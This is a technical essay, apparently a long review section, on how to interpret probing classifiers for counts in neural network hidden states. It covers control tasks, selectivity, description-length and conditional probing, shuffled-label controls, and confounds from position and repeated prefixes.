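$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property $T$ before the representation $R$ is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A network computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, and no computation can add information about $T$. If the computation is reversible, it loses none either, so the representation contains exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does, and $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$.

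On this view, there is no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task. A probe's cross-entropy loss is never below $H(T \mid R)$, so a better probe gives a tighter estimate of the information, and researchers should use the best one available, however large. Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorisation is part of knowing a language.

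Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP probe often mislabeled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspected that the probe itself was combining cues. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, and that misleading errors should be addressed by using a better probe.

The objection also holds for counts, as far as the information in a hidden state is concerned. Pimentel and colleagues assume that every hidden state is unique to its sentence and position, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for standard language models. In such models, a single state therefore determines the count.

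It has less force where the network merges different prefixes. Take a transformer with one layer and no position vectors. Its hidden state depends only on the current symbol and on the proportions of the symbols read so far, so `([(` and `[((` produce the same state. The state has lost the order of the prefix, and whether it still determines the count is a real question with no guaranteed answer. (Here it does not, as the run of identical brackets showed.)

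A count probe may well fail to extract a count even when the hidden state is guaranteed to contain it. Nikolaou and colleagues have an algorithm that recovers the input exactly. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed hidden state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. This requires the hidden states at all positions and access to the network. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. A count probe has only one state at a time and perhaps a few thousand labelled examples.

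### What selectivity measures when nothing is lost

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction with the same mathematics. They split the probe's cross-entropy loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + D$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average number of extra bits needed when using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. The loss can therefore be low because the representation contains a lot of information or because the probe has learned the mapping well.

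Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks are equivalent to a method from Pimentel and colleagues that randomises the representation instead of the labels. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. This doesn't hold in the original task, because the word can be identified from the hidden state and determines the label. Their experiment also gives limited support. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement, since accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly. A researcher could still choose quite different probes depending on the criterion.

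The decomposition is more useful without the independence assumption. Suppose that the hidden state identifies the prefix and that the control labels are some fixed function of the prefix. Neither the count nor the control label is then uncertain given the state, and the information terms drop out:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{control}} - \text{loss}_{\text{real}} = D_{\text{control}} - D_{\text{real}}$$

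Selectivity in bits is then the difference between how well the probe learned the count and how well it learned the random labels, both of which the state fully determines. It measures how much easier the count was to learn, for this probe and this amount of data. Hewitt and Liang's version uses accuracy, so the equation doesn't apply to it exactly, but the interpretation is the same. Pimentel and colleagues are right that selectivity can't measure how much information a lossless state contains, but this interpretation answers much of their objection, since a researcher may want to know how accessible the information is.

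They concede this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously. Their experiments show why that is needed. In six of eleven languages, they extracted slightly less information about parts of speech from BERT, Google's 2018 language model, than from fixed word vectors. Under their assumptions, BERT's states can't contain less of this information than the word vectors do, because the states identify the word. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of learning the mapping from a finite training set.

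### Measuring effort with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly measure the effort needed to predict labels from hidden states. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, the message is short.

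One version, the online code, works with an ordinary probe. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 C$ bits each for $C$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end of the data. If the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length is

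$$L = t_1 \log_2 C - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

For example, suppose there are 8,000 examples and ten equally common counts, so that encoding each count with a blind guess takes 3.3 bits. A probe that guesses blindly for the first 500 examples and then always assigns probability 1 to the correct count needs about 1,700 bits in total. A probe that guesses blindly for the first 4,000 needs about 13,300 bits, even though both finish with perfect accuracy.

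Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a two-layer MLP of 1,000 units per layer. Accuracies are in per cent and code lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

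At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. A word has the same embedding in every sentence, which suits a task with one label per word, while real tags sometimes depend on context. But the code for the random labels is 1.7 times as long as the code for the real ones. Across ten probe settings that varied in size and depth, accuracy at this layer was higher on the control task in eight cases, but the control task's code was never shorter.

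Their other version adds an explicit penalty for the probe's weights and removes unneeded hidden units during training. At the first recurrent layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task. This pruning automates Hewitt and Liang's manual search for a small probe that still worked.

Description length suits counts better than the original control task does, because it doesn't require word types. A code length still depends on the probe family and the size of the dataset, so it means little without another to compare it with. A short code also doesn't distinguish a count from something correlated with it.

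### Subtracting what the input already gives

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) answer Pimentel and colleagues with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and plain versions contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain one is useful to a reader without the key. They therefore use $\mathcal{V}$-information, which counts only the bits that some probe in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. If the family contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information and Pimentel and colleagues' objection applies again. If it contains only linear softmax probes, a network can create usable information by rearranging the information it already has.

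They also address the problem of word identity. They train one probe on a baseline $B$, such as the word's embedding, joined to the hidden state $h$. A second probe receives the same baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The score is the difference in performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The score reflects only the information that the hidden state adds to the baseline, and it does not fall if the hidden state has lost information that the baseline already supplies.

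This bears on the question Hewitt and Liang left open. When Hewitt and colleagues compared ELMo's layers with the embeddings in the usual way, the first recurrent layer had an advantage over the embeddings of 0.20 bits for coarse part-of-speech tags, and the second had 0.16. When the probe also received the embeddings, the advantages were 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the two layers halved, so word identity explained part of it, but the first layer stayed ahead. Voita and Titov's code lengths also favour the first layer. The reversal in selectivity therefore seems to reflect how well the probe can recognise words from each layer more than how well each layer encodes parts of speech.

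For counts, the baseline in conditional probing could be the current symbol or the position. The hidden state may hold only a proportion $k/t$, while the baseline supplies the $1/t$ that a linear softmax probe needs to read the exact count. Conditional probing would then attribute the count to the hidden state, even though the probe can read it only after the experimenter adds the position.

### Control tasks in current work

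Control tasks remain standard advice. Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their standards for probing research, together with using the least expressive probe that will do. They describe the control as random labels assigned to inputs but omit the requirement that every occurrence of a word type get the same label, so a reader could build either the original control or a shuffled one. *Excess Separability* (2026) holds that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control, and adds a second baseline, the best classifier that uses surface differences alone. *Before the Choice* (2026) accepts that hidden states contain no information that the input lacks, and defines the goal as finding out how the network organises and possibly uses that information.

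Controls still reveal errors that accuracy alone would not. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), MLP probes for the colour of an object had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models tested, but the control probes did as well or better. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed by listing them all, regardless of the hidden state. Lenient scoring can inflate a count probe's accuracy in the same way if only a few counts are common.

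A single control run is also a single random draw. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its scores with two kinds of random control and divides by the spread of each, because the controls differ more in spread than in average. Small differences between real scores can also depend on the random seed. When Voita and Titov retrained their tagging probe, the first recurrent layer of ELMo scored 0.17 points higher than the second with one seed and 0.10 points lower with another.

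## What shuffling the counts tests and what it leaves untested

A random label for each symbol is too easy a control for bracket strings. Even with a large vocabulary, such labels are a poor comparison for a property that depends on context. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) assigns control labels by word type and probes two language models for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies. Selectivity is negative throughout training because word identity is easier for the probe to read from the hidden state than these properties are. The same problem would arise with a running count.

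Researchers who probe for counts usually scramble the counts as a control. Tiwari and colleagues randomised the target values while keeping the hidden states, and cited Hewitt and Liang for the method. But Hewitt and Liang had contrasted their own control task with giving each example its own random label. They associated that procedure with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used it to find out how much an image classifier can memorise.

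### The procedure

The shuffled-target control has four steps:

1. Take the training pairs of hidden states and true counts, and reassign the counts at random among the hidden states.
2. Train a new probe of the same design, with the same settings, on the scrambled pairs.
3. Score this probe on the test set.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the true counts.

If four training examples have the counts 1, 2, 1 and 0, a shuffle might give them 0, 1, 1 and 2. Each count stays as common as before. The test set usually keeps its true counts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, permutes the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged.

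### What score to expect

After the shuffle, the training counts are independent of the hidden states. The probe can learn how common each count is, but nothing about which count belongs to which state. Let $p_c$ be the share of test examples with count $c$, and suppose that the control probe answers $c$ in a share $q_c$ of cases, whatever the true count is. Its expected accuracy is then

$$\sum_c q_c\,p_c \;\le\; \max_c p_c$$

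The left side is a weighted average of the class frequencies, so it can't exceed the largest one, the majority-class rate. A probe reaches this limit by always predicting the most common count. The limit doesn't depend on probe capacity.

The bound is only approximate if the test set keeps its true counts, because these counts depend on the hidden states and a probe may guess the most common count more often for some kinds of state than for others. If the experimenter also shuffles the test counts, the bound holds exactly on average.

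A probe that memorises single examples usually scores below the limit. Given a new hidden state, it returns something like the label of the most similar training example. After the shuffle, this label is a random draw from the training counts, so $q_c = p_c$ and the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_c p_c^2$$

Psychologists call the sum of squares "proportional chance" and the majority-class rate "maximum chance" (Schlottmann, 1989, *A BASIC program for classification analysis using proportional and maximum chance estimates*). In Schlottmann's invented data, 314 people fall into diagnostic groups of 30, 75 and 209, and a procedure classifies 63.7% of them correctly. That is well above proportional chance, at 50.9%, but below the 66.6% one could get by classifying everyone as normal.

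Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the held-out score depends little on capacity. They trained several networks on images from ten classes with random labels. The networks fitted at least 99.3% of the training labels but scored 9.8% to 10.6% on new images. With real labels, the same designs scored between 50% and 89%.

Probes on language models behave the same way. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probe accuracies from 69% to 91% for thirteen models on a three-way classification task. After shuffling, every control score is between 32.6% and 34.1%.

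Control scores near the baseline do not rule out memorisation of the training set or spurious correlations, although Tiwari and colleagues read them as evidence against both. A probe that memorises the whole training set also scores near the baseline on held-out examples. Shuffling the counts removes any spurious correlation between hidden states and counts along with the genuine one, so the control probe cannot use it even if the real probe does.

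### How selectivity can favour the larger probe

Suppose that the round-bracket counter in a set of Shuffle-2 strings has these depths:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of examples | .30 | .30 | .20 | .12 | .08 |

A constant guess of 0 or 1 scores 30%. A memorising probe scores .0900 + .0900 + .0400 + .0144 + .0064, or about 24%. Now take a linear probe that is too small to memorise thousands of examples, and an MLP that is large enough to do so. Let them score 85% and 97% on the true counts:

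| Probe | True counts | Shuffled counts | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85% | 30% | 55 |
| Memorising MLP | 97% | 24% | 73 |

The MLP leads by 12 points in accuracy and by 18 in selectivity. The extra six points come from memorising, which lowers the control score when the counts are shuffled. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, memorising raises the control score, and their large MLPs lost most of their selectivity that way. With shuffled counts, a researcher who picks the probe with the highest selectivity may therefore pick the one most able to do the counting itself.

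The size of this bonus depends on how often each count occurs. If one count makes up half of the examples and the rest are spread thinly over many counts, the bonus approaches 25 points, because a constant guess scores 50% and a memorising probe about 25%. If all counts are equally common, there is no bonus, and selectivity is just accuracy minus a constant. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) came close to this case in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, where they trained MLP probes to predict whether two countries share a border. Control accuracies were between 49% and 52% for all six models, so selectivity added almost no information to the real accuracies of 81% to 87%.

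### What the control catches

The control is still worth running, because its score shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from unbalanced labels. It is also a better reference than one divided by the number of classes. In *Refit the Probe*, which allows eleven bracket depths, a blind guess would be right 9.1% of the time. The control probes score about 24%, the same as a baseline that knows only the position. (Swapping whole sequences of depths between strings leaves the link between depth and position intact.)

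Shuffling can also reveal faults in the procedure if it is done early enough. Suppose an experimenter uses all the data to pick the 50 activations most correlated with the count, and only then splits off a test set. This leaks information about the test counts into the probe. If the experimenter shuffles all the counts at the start and repeats every step, the selection will find activations that happen to correlate with the shuffled counts in both the training and test sets. The control score will then rise above chance, which reveals the leak. Shuffling the training counts after the selection would not reveal it.

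A control probe that memorises can similarly reveal test examples that also appear in the training set, but only if both copies have the same shuffled count.

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) gives the general rule that the whole procedure, including training, should be rerun for each shuffle. *Condition-Specific LC Retention Time Prediction*, a chemistry study with 105 compounds, follows this rule closely, repeating the feature selection, tuning and final fit for each of 100 shuffles.

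To test for memorisation, the experimenter has to report the control probe's accuracy on its own training examples. If that accuracy is far above the majority-class rate, the probe can memorise arbitrary labels.

High selectivity rules out only the weak hypothesis that the hidden states and the counts are independent. This is the null hypothesis given in the documentation of scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score*, a standard software tool for such tests. Hidden states can be statistically related to a count without encoding it. For example, the round-bracket depth is never 0 after an opening round bracket, so a probe could beat the control using a state that records only the latest symbol. With shuffled counts, high selectivity therefore indicates only that the states carry some information related to the count, which may be the position or the current symbol. This is a weaker conclusion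 than that of Barez and colleagues, who take high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, pair the label shuffle with a test of whether the classifier relies on combinations of features. They permute each feature separately among examples of the same class. This could help with the problem of fractions. Suppose one activation holds the fraction $k/t$ and another holds the position $t$. Among examples with count 3, a state at position 10 has the fraction 0.3, but the permutation may replace it with 0.15 from a state at position 20. A probe that multiplies the two activations would then answer 1.5 instead of 3, while a probe that reads the count from a single activation would be unaffected. Real hidden states spread both quantities over many activations, so a drop in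 accuracy would be harder to interpret.

### Shuffling, redrawing and renaming

Researchers use "randomising" to mean at least three operations, which lead to different control scores. Shuffling moves the existing counts between examples. Redrawing gives each example a new count from a random number generator. Renaming applies one fixed permutation to the classes. For example, every 0 becomes a 2 and every 1 becomes a 0.

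For the two probes in the worked example, the expected control scores are:

| Operation | Linear probe | Memorising MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the counts | 30% | 24% |
| Redraw in proportion to the true frequencies | 30% | 24% |
| Redraw with all five depths equally likely | 20% | 20% |
| Rename in both training and test sets | 85% | 97% |
| Rename every count in the training set only | at most 15% | at most 3% |

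Redrawing the labels with equal probabilities hides their imbalance. The control score is 20% no matter how common depth 0 is, and the linear probe's selectivity rises from 55 to 65. In chemistry, *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) compares the options for regression, using models built for a shuffled response and models built for random numbers.

Renaming doesn't make the task any harder for a softmax probe. Let $\sigma$ be the permutation, and let the original probe have the weights $W_c$ and the bias $b_c$ for class $c$. Build a second probe by moving each class's weights to its new name:

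$$W'_{\sigma(c)} = W_c, \qquad b'_{\sigma(c)} = b_c$$

For every hidden state, the second probe gives class $\sigma(c)$ the same probability that the first gave to $c$. The second probe therefore has the same loss and accuracy on the renamed counts as the first has on the true counts. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this, because the weights are the same numbers in a different order. The same holds for an MLP, where only the output layer needs reordering. The lowest attainable loss is the same for both tasks, so selectivity is zero apart from differences between training runs.

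If the test set keeps its true counts, the renamed probe is scored as wrong whenever it identifies the count correctly. It can be scored as right only where the original probe would have erred, which gives the limits in the last row.

Singh writes the control labels as $\pi(c_i(t))$ and scores the control probe on the original validation set. The notation applies $\pi$ to the count, which would rename the classes, but Singh describes it as a random perturbation of the training labels, which suggests a shuffle. That description could also mean that only some labels change, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where each label had a fixed probability of being replaced. The control accuracy would help distinguish these readings, because it should be near the majority-class rate after a shuffle and near zero after a renaming that changes every count.

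For ridge regression, renaming the counts is a useful control because it shows whether the network's code puts them in order. Suppose that the counts 0 to 4 are equally common and lie at equal steps along a line in the hidden state. If the experimenter renames them 2, 0, 4, 1 and 3 in both the training and test sets, the R² of the best straight-line fit falls from 1 to 0.09. If the network instead gives each count its own coordinate, a regression can fit the new numbers as easily as the old ones, and R² stays close to 1.

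### Repeated shuffles and significance

A single shuffle can mislead when two counts are about equally common. Suppose, in the worked example, that all prefixes of the same depth have the same hidden state, and that the probe can treat the five states separately. After the shuffle, each state is paired with a mixture of all five counts, in which 0 and 1 are the most common and nearly equal. The probe predicts whichever of the two is slightly more common at that state. If 0 is more common among the prefixes whose true count is 0, the probe gets all of those prefixes right, and likewise for 1. The control score is therefore 0%, 30% or 60%, each about a third of the time, and it averages 30% over many shuffles.

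Something similar may explain the results of Kokot and Poelman (2025) in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*. They made three shuffled controls per task and calculated selectivity as the probe's gain in accuracy over the controls, divided by the control accuracy. Their best probe for telling yes/no questions from other questions in Arabic had an accuracy of 85.7% and a mean selectivity of 0.20, which implies a control accuracy of about 71%. The figures for Japanese imply about 40%. Both control accuracies should be near 50%, because the two kinds of question are almost equally common in the data. A small test set could also produce such deviations.

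With more shuffles, the control scores provide a significance test. If $b$ of $N$ control probes do at least as well as the real one, the chemistry study of retention times calculates

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+N}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 1/4 with three shuffles and 1/11 with ten. It takes 19 shuffles to reach 0.05. With 100, the default in scikit-learn, the minimum is just below 0.01.

The main difficulty with count probes is that almost any result is statistically significant. With 2,000 independent test examples and a majority-class rate of 30%, the standard error of a constant guess is about one percentage point, so a probe with 34% accuracy would be clearly significant but useless as a counter. This calculation assumes that the examples are independent, but neighbouring positions in a string have similar hidden states and similar counts. If the experimenter shuffles the counts position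 by position, the control scores vary too little and the p-value is too small. *Refit the Probe* avoids this by moving whole sequences of counts between strings.

### Error reduction for regression

A regression probe has no accuracy to subtract, so Liétard and colleagues use the share of the control probe's error that the real probe removes:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on true targets}}{\text{error on shuffled targets}}$$

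The score is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does only as well as the control, and negative for one that does worse. Kokot and Poelman use the same formula with mean squared error and call it selectivity.

If the control probe learns to predict the mean, its mean squared error equals the variance of the counts, and error reduction is the same as R². A control probe that memorises does worse. It answers with a random draw from the training counts, and the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. The error reduction then becomes

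$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{1+R^2}{2}$$

so even a real probe with an R² of zero would score 0.5. In the worked example, the variance of the depths is about 1.56. Two probes with a typical error of one whole bracket would score 0.36 if the control predicts the mean and 0.68 if it memorises. As with accuracy, the measure rewards the probe that overfits its control task.

Liétard and colleagues met this problem when predicting countries' populations. With a linear probe, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models on the true populations, but its control error was even larger, and its error reduction of 0.372 was the highest of the six.

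Kokot and Poelman probed for the number of tokens in a question, rescaled to a common range, among other targets. Their best probe, for Russian, had a mean squared error of 0.004 and a selectivity of 0.68. The best model that used only subword frequencies, for Arabic, had an error of 0.032 and a selectivity of 0.60. The errors differ by a factor of eight, but the selectivities are close because the implied control errors also differ, at about 0.013 and 0.08. Some of these differences may come from the languages. A count study that reports error reduction should therefore also give the error in whole counts for both the real probe and the control.

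## Position, length and repeated prefixes as rival explanations

A probe can score far above a shuffled control without reading the count. Counts tend to rise with position and length, and the same short prefixes occur in many different strings. A probe can use any of these patterns to predict the count.

### How well position predicts a count

Suppose that each symbol in a string is the target symbol with probability one half, independently of the others, and that lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 50. A probe reads the last hidden state of each string and predicts the count $K$. At position $t$, the count has mean $t/2$ and variance $t/4$, so the best prediction from position alone is $t/2$. The total variance is the variance of this prediction plus the average variance around it:

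$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{4} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[t]}{4} = \frac{208.25}{4} + \frac{25.5}{4} \approx 52.1 + 6.4$$

Position accounts for 52.1 of 58.4, which is an R² of about 0.89. If the target has probability $p$ and the longest string has $N$ symbols, the same calculation gives

$$R^2 = \frac{p(N-1)}{p(N-1) + 6(1-p)}$$

The formula also holds if the probe reads every position of every string, even though early positions are then more common than late ones. With $N = 50$, R² is 0.73 when the target has probability one quarter and exactly 1 when every symbol is the target, as in a list of identical items.

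In the example with probability one half, a probe that knows only the position has an R² of 0.89 and a typical error of 2.5. It gives the exact count 19% of the time, compared with a majority-class rate of 4%. A probe trained on shuffled counts would have an R² near zero, so a researcher who subtracts that R² would attribute the whole 0.89 to the count.

Position explains none of the variance in some counts, such as the net number of a's in the random strings of Zhang and Li. That count goes up and down equally often, so its mean is zero at every position. Position partly predicts bracket depth. In Dyck-1, every symbol changes the depth by one, so depth is odd at odd positions and even at even ones, which rules out half the possible answers. The two balanced strings of length 4 are `(())` and `()()`. Their depths agree at positions 1, 3 and 4, so position alone gives the right depth in seven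 of the eight cases, while always guessing the most common depth, 1, is right in only four.

Most transformers add a position vector to each token, so a probe has easy access to position. Leaving these vectors out doesn't solve the problem. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that probes can recover absolute position from such models, and that the information builds up over the first few layers. The paper conjectures that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens it can attend to. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different source: vectors at nearby positions resemble each other more than vectors far apart. They find this pattern in randomly initialised networks as well as trained ones. (A run of identical symbols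 is an exception, since all its states are then the same.)

### Comparing states at the same position

The simplest control is to fit and test the probe at one position. Zhang and Li did this with the number of a's before position 64, where their probe was right in every test string. They also fitted three baselines:

| Input to the linear readout | R² | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the current token | −0.0005 | 9.6% |
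| Hidden states with shuffled counts | −0.014 | 10.2% |
| Current token and the true net counts of a and b | 0.669 | 19.6% |

Always guessing the mean would give an exact match of about 11.5%, so the first two baselines contain no useful information. The third tests the possibility that the network tracks only the net count, which is all the task requires. In random strings of these four symbols, the net count of a's explains exactly two thirds of the variance in the raw count, which agrees with the measured 0.669. The hidden state must therefore contain more than a linear readout of the net counts can supply. Zhang and Li note that the comparison doesn't exclude a nonlinear encoding of the net counts.

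With data from many positions, the experimenter can shuffle the counts only among states at the same position. A control probe can then learn the average count at each position but not which string has which count. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* provides an example to follow, although it doesn't concern counts. The researchers took hidden states from chains of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, and inserted them one at a time into a run in which the model had to answer directly. They labelled each state by whether the answer was correct and trained a linear probe to predict the label. Early states lead to correct answers more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by using only a state's position in the chain.

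They used two controls. The origin control gives all states at one position the same random label, drawn so that the overall success rate stays the same. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, separately in each of the five parts of the data used for cross-validation. The scores are AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over 25 tasks, they were:

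| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

On average, position contributes little here, but it matters more in some tasks. On multistep arithmetic, the Llama probe scored 0.879 and its within-position control scored 0.699. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 probes, but positive selectivity is a weak standard. The Qwen probe for causal judgement scored only 0.524, and its selectivity was positive because the control happened to fall below 0.5.

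The origin control scores higher on average, probably because its labels can change completely from one position to the next, while real success rates change less, so a probe gains more on the control from identifying the position. For counts, the real task could easily score higher instead. The average count rises steadily with position, which a linear probe can follow with one weight, while the origin control would require it to memorise an arbitrary count for each position. A count probe could then have high selectivity against the origin control while using only position, so the within-position control is the one to use.

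In the example with probability one half, a within-position control would reach an R² of up to 0.89, leaving a perfect probe a selectivity of only 0.11. It is clearer to report how much of the remaining variance the probe explains:

$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2}{1 - R^2_{\text{position}}}$$

A probe with an overall R² of 0.95, which sounds excellent, explains only 54% of the variance among states at the same position.

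### Varying count and length independently

An experimenter could also remove the advantage of length by drawing each string's length uniformly from 20 to 50, drawing the count uniformly from 0 to 20 regardless of length, and putting the target symbols in random places. The final count then has no correlation with length. The running count still rises with position inside each string, so this works only for probes on the final state. The method is also impossible where all items are identical, as in the lists that Dai and Fan gave to large models, unless something else in the prompt varies the length.

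With this design, a probe could still be reading the fraction of symbols that are targets instead of their count. The count is the length times this fraction, so if it is independent of length, it must vary with the fraction. In these strings, a straight-line fit to the fraction alone predicts the count with an R² of about 0.78. Separating the count from both length and fraction requires some pairs of strings with the same count and different lengths, and others with the same fraction and different counts.

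Testing a probe on longer strings than it was trained on can also expose a shortcut. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) fitted a ridge probe for depth to two-layer transformers that read properly nested strings of 20 bracket types. On strings like those in its training set, the probe had an R² of 0.44. When they trained it on strings of at most 64 symbols and tested it on strings of at least 128, the R² was −2.20. The mean squared error rose from 0.60 to 22.78, so the typical error went from less than one bracket to almost five. The transformers themselves had been trained on strings of up to 512 symbols, and still predicted at least 99.4% of closing brackets far from their openings correctly.

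Sharma and colleagues prefer to report the correlation between predicted and true depth, which fell from 0.67 to 0.18, because the scale of the depths differs between the test sets. But a probe that read depth from a straight line in the hidden state would have kept working on a wider range, so this one had learned something that correlates with depth mainly in short strings. That could be position or the ratio of depth to position, which shrinks as strings get longer. The correlation was also only 0.40 to 0.45 within separate parts of the string, as expected if differences between positions accounted for some of the overall 0.67.

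### Equal prefixes in training and test sets

In a causal network, strings that begin with the same symbols have the same hidden states until they diverge. The test set may therefore contain exact copies of training states, with the same counts. A probe that has memorised the training set predicts the counts for these copies correctly without generalising.

Bracket languages make this likely because they have few short prefixes. Dyck-1 has 2 valid prefixes of length 2, 6 of length 4, 20 of length 6 and 252 of length 10. The next table supposes that 8,000 training states are spread evenly over positions 1 to 50, or 160 per position, and that all valid prefixes of a given length are equally likely. It gives the chance that a test state has a copy in the training set:

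| Prefix length | Dyck-1 prefixes | Chance of a copy | Shuffle-2 prefixes | Chance of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 60 | 93% |
| 6 | 20 | 99.97% | 700 | 20% |
| 10 | 252 | 47% | 116,424 | 0.1% |

Over all 50 positions, about 19% of the Dyck-1 test states would be copies of training states. A memorising probe that got 75% of the new prefixes right would then score about 80% overall. Real samples probably contain more copies, because some prefixes are more common than others and short strings have only early positions. Tiwari and colleagues used a training set of this size and describe no step to keep identical prefixes on the same side of the split, so some of their Dyck-1 accuracy may come from memorised prefixes.

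A shuffled control would not detect memorised prefixes, because it usually gives copies of the same state different counts. The experimenter can instead draw one random count for each distinct prefix and use it wherever that prefix occurs, in both the training and test sets. The original control task did the same with words. If 19% of test states are copies of training states and chance accuracy is 10%, Hewitt and Liang's ceiling for control accuracy is about 27%. A shuffled control would stay near 10%, so memorised prefixes could add up to about 17 percentage points.

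Using fixed random labels instead of shuffled ones makes a difference only if inputs recur. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) studies transformers with about 6,000 parameters and only 128 or 256 possible inputs, and fits its control probe to fixed random labels with the same class sizes as the real ones. If each input enters the cross-validation once, the control probe's training data never include the label of a held-out input, so the result is the same as with shuffled labels.

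A prefix-disjoint split, in which no prefix occurs in both the training and test sets, can also remove copies. Splitting by string still leaves shared prefixes, because every nonempty Dyck-1 string starts with `(`. One method is to group strings by their first six symbols, put each group entirely in one set, and score only positions from 6 onwards, so that no scored prefix occurs in both sets. There is little to test before position 6, since a training set of this size contains nearly every possible state.

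Even if the training and test sets share no prefixes, they can contain identical states when the network maps different prefixes to the same state. For example, a one-layer transformer without position vectors gives `(()(` and `()((` the same state, and both have depth 2. A probe that learns the depth from one can get the other right without generalising, because the network has already mapped them to the same state. These duplicate states are less of a problem than repeated prefixes, but the experimenter should still count them.

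### Whether disjoint splits replace control tasks

Datta and colleagues tested their letter-count probes only on new words, and argue that this makes control tasks unnecessary. A probe that had memorised a label for each word would be at chance on the test set, so they reason that above-chance accuracy must come from the hidden state. They add that the number of letters can't be inferred from a token's identity without knowing its spelling, and that a linear probe without a bias has little capacity to memorise.

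They also write that Hewitt and Liang accept this kind of design as a valid safeguard. Hewitt and Liang do mention "careful task design" as one way researchers put accuracies in context. But their warning that an expressive probe can learn the task itself applies just as much when the test words are new.

The argument is right about whole words but weaker for words of several tokens, where Datta and colleagues consider memorisation "structurally impossible" because the combination of tokens is new. Suppose a new word has two tokens, one containing the letter once and the other twice, and both appeared in training words, though not together. If the hidden state holds something like the sum of the token vectors, a linear probe can memorise each token's contribution instead of the whole word's count, and add the two to get three. Datta and colleagues avoid this in their single-token probes,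 because the training and test tokens are disjoint. For whole words, a probe trained on the sum of the token embeddings, with the same split, would measure how well counts can be predicted this way.

A disjoint split also doesn't control for features that generalise. Words with three e's tend to be longer than words with none in both the training and test sets. Datta and colleagues balanced the number of words for each count, but this doesn't balance their lengths. Similarly, in the random strings at the start of this section, position predicts the count with an R² of 0.89 even if every test prefix is new. An MLP probe that multiplies a fraction by a position also works on new prefixes, because it applies a rule.

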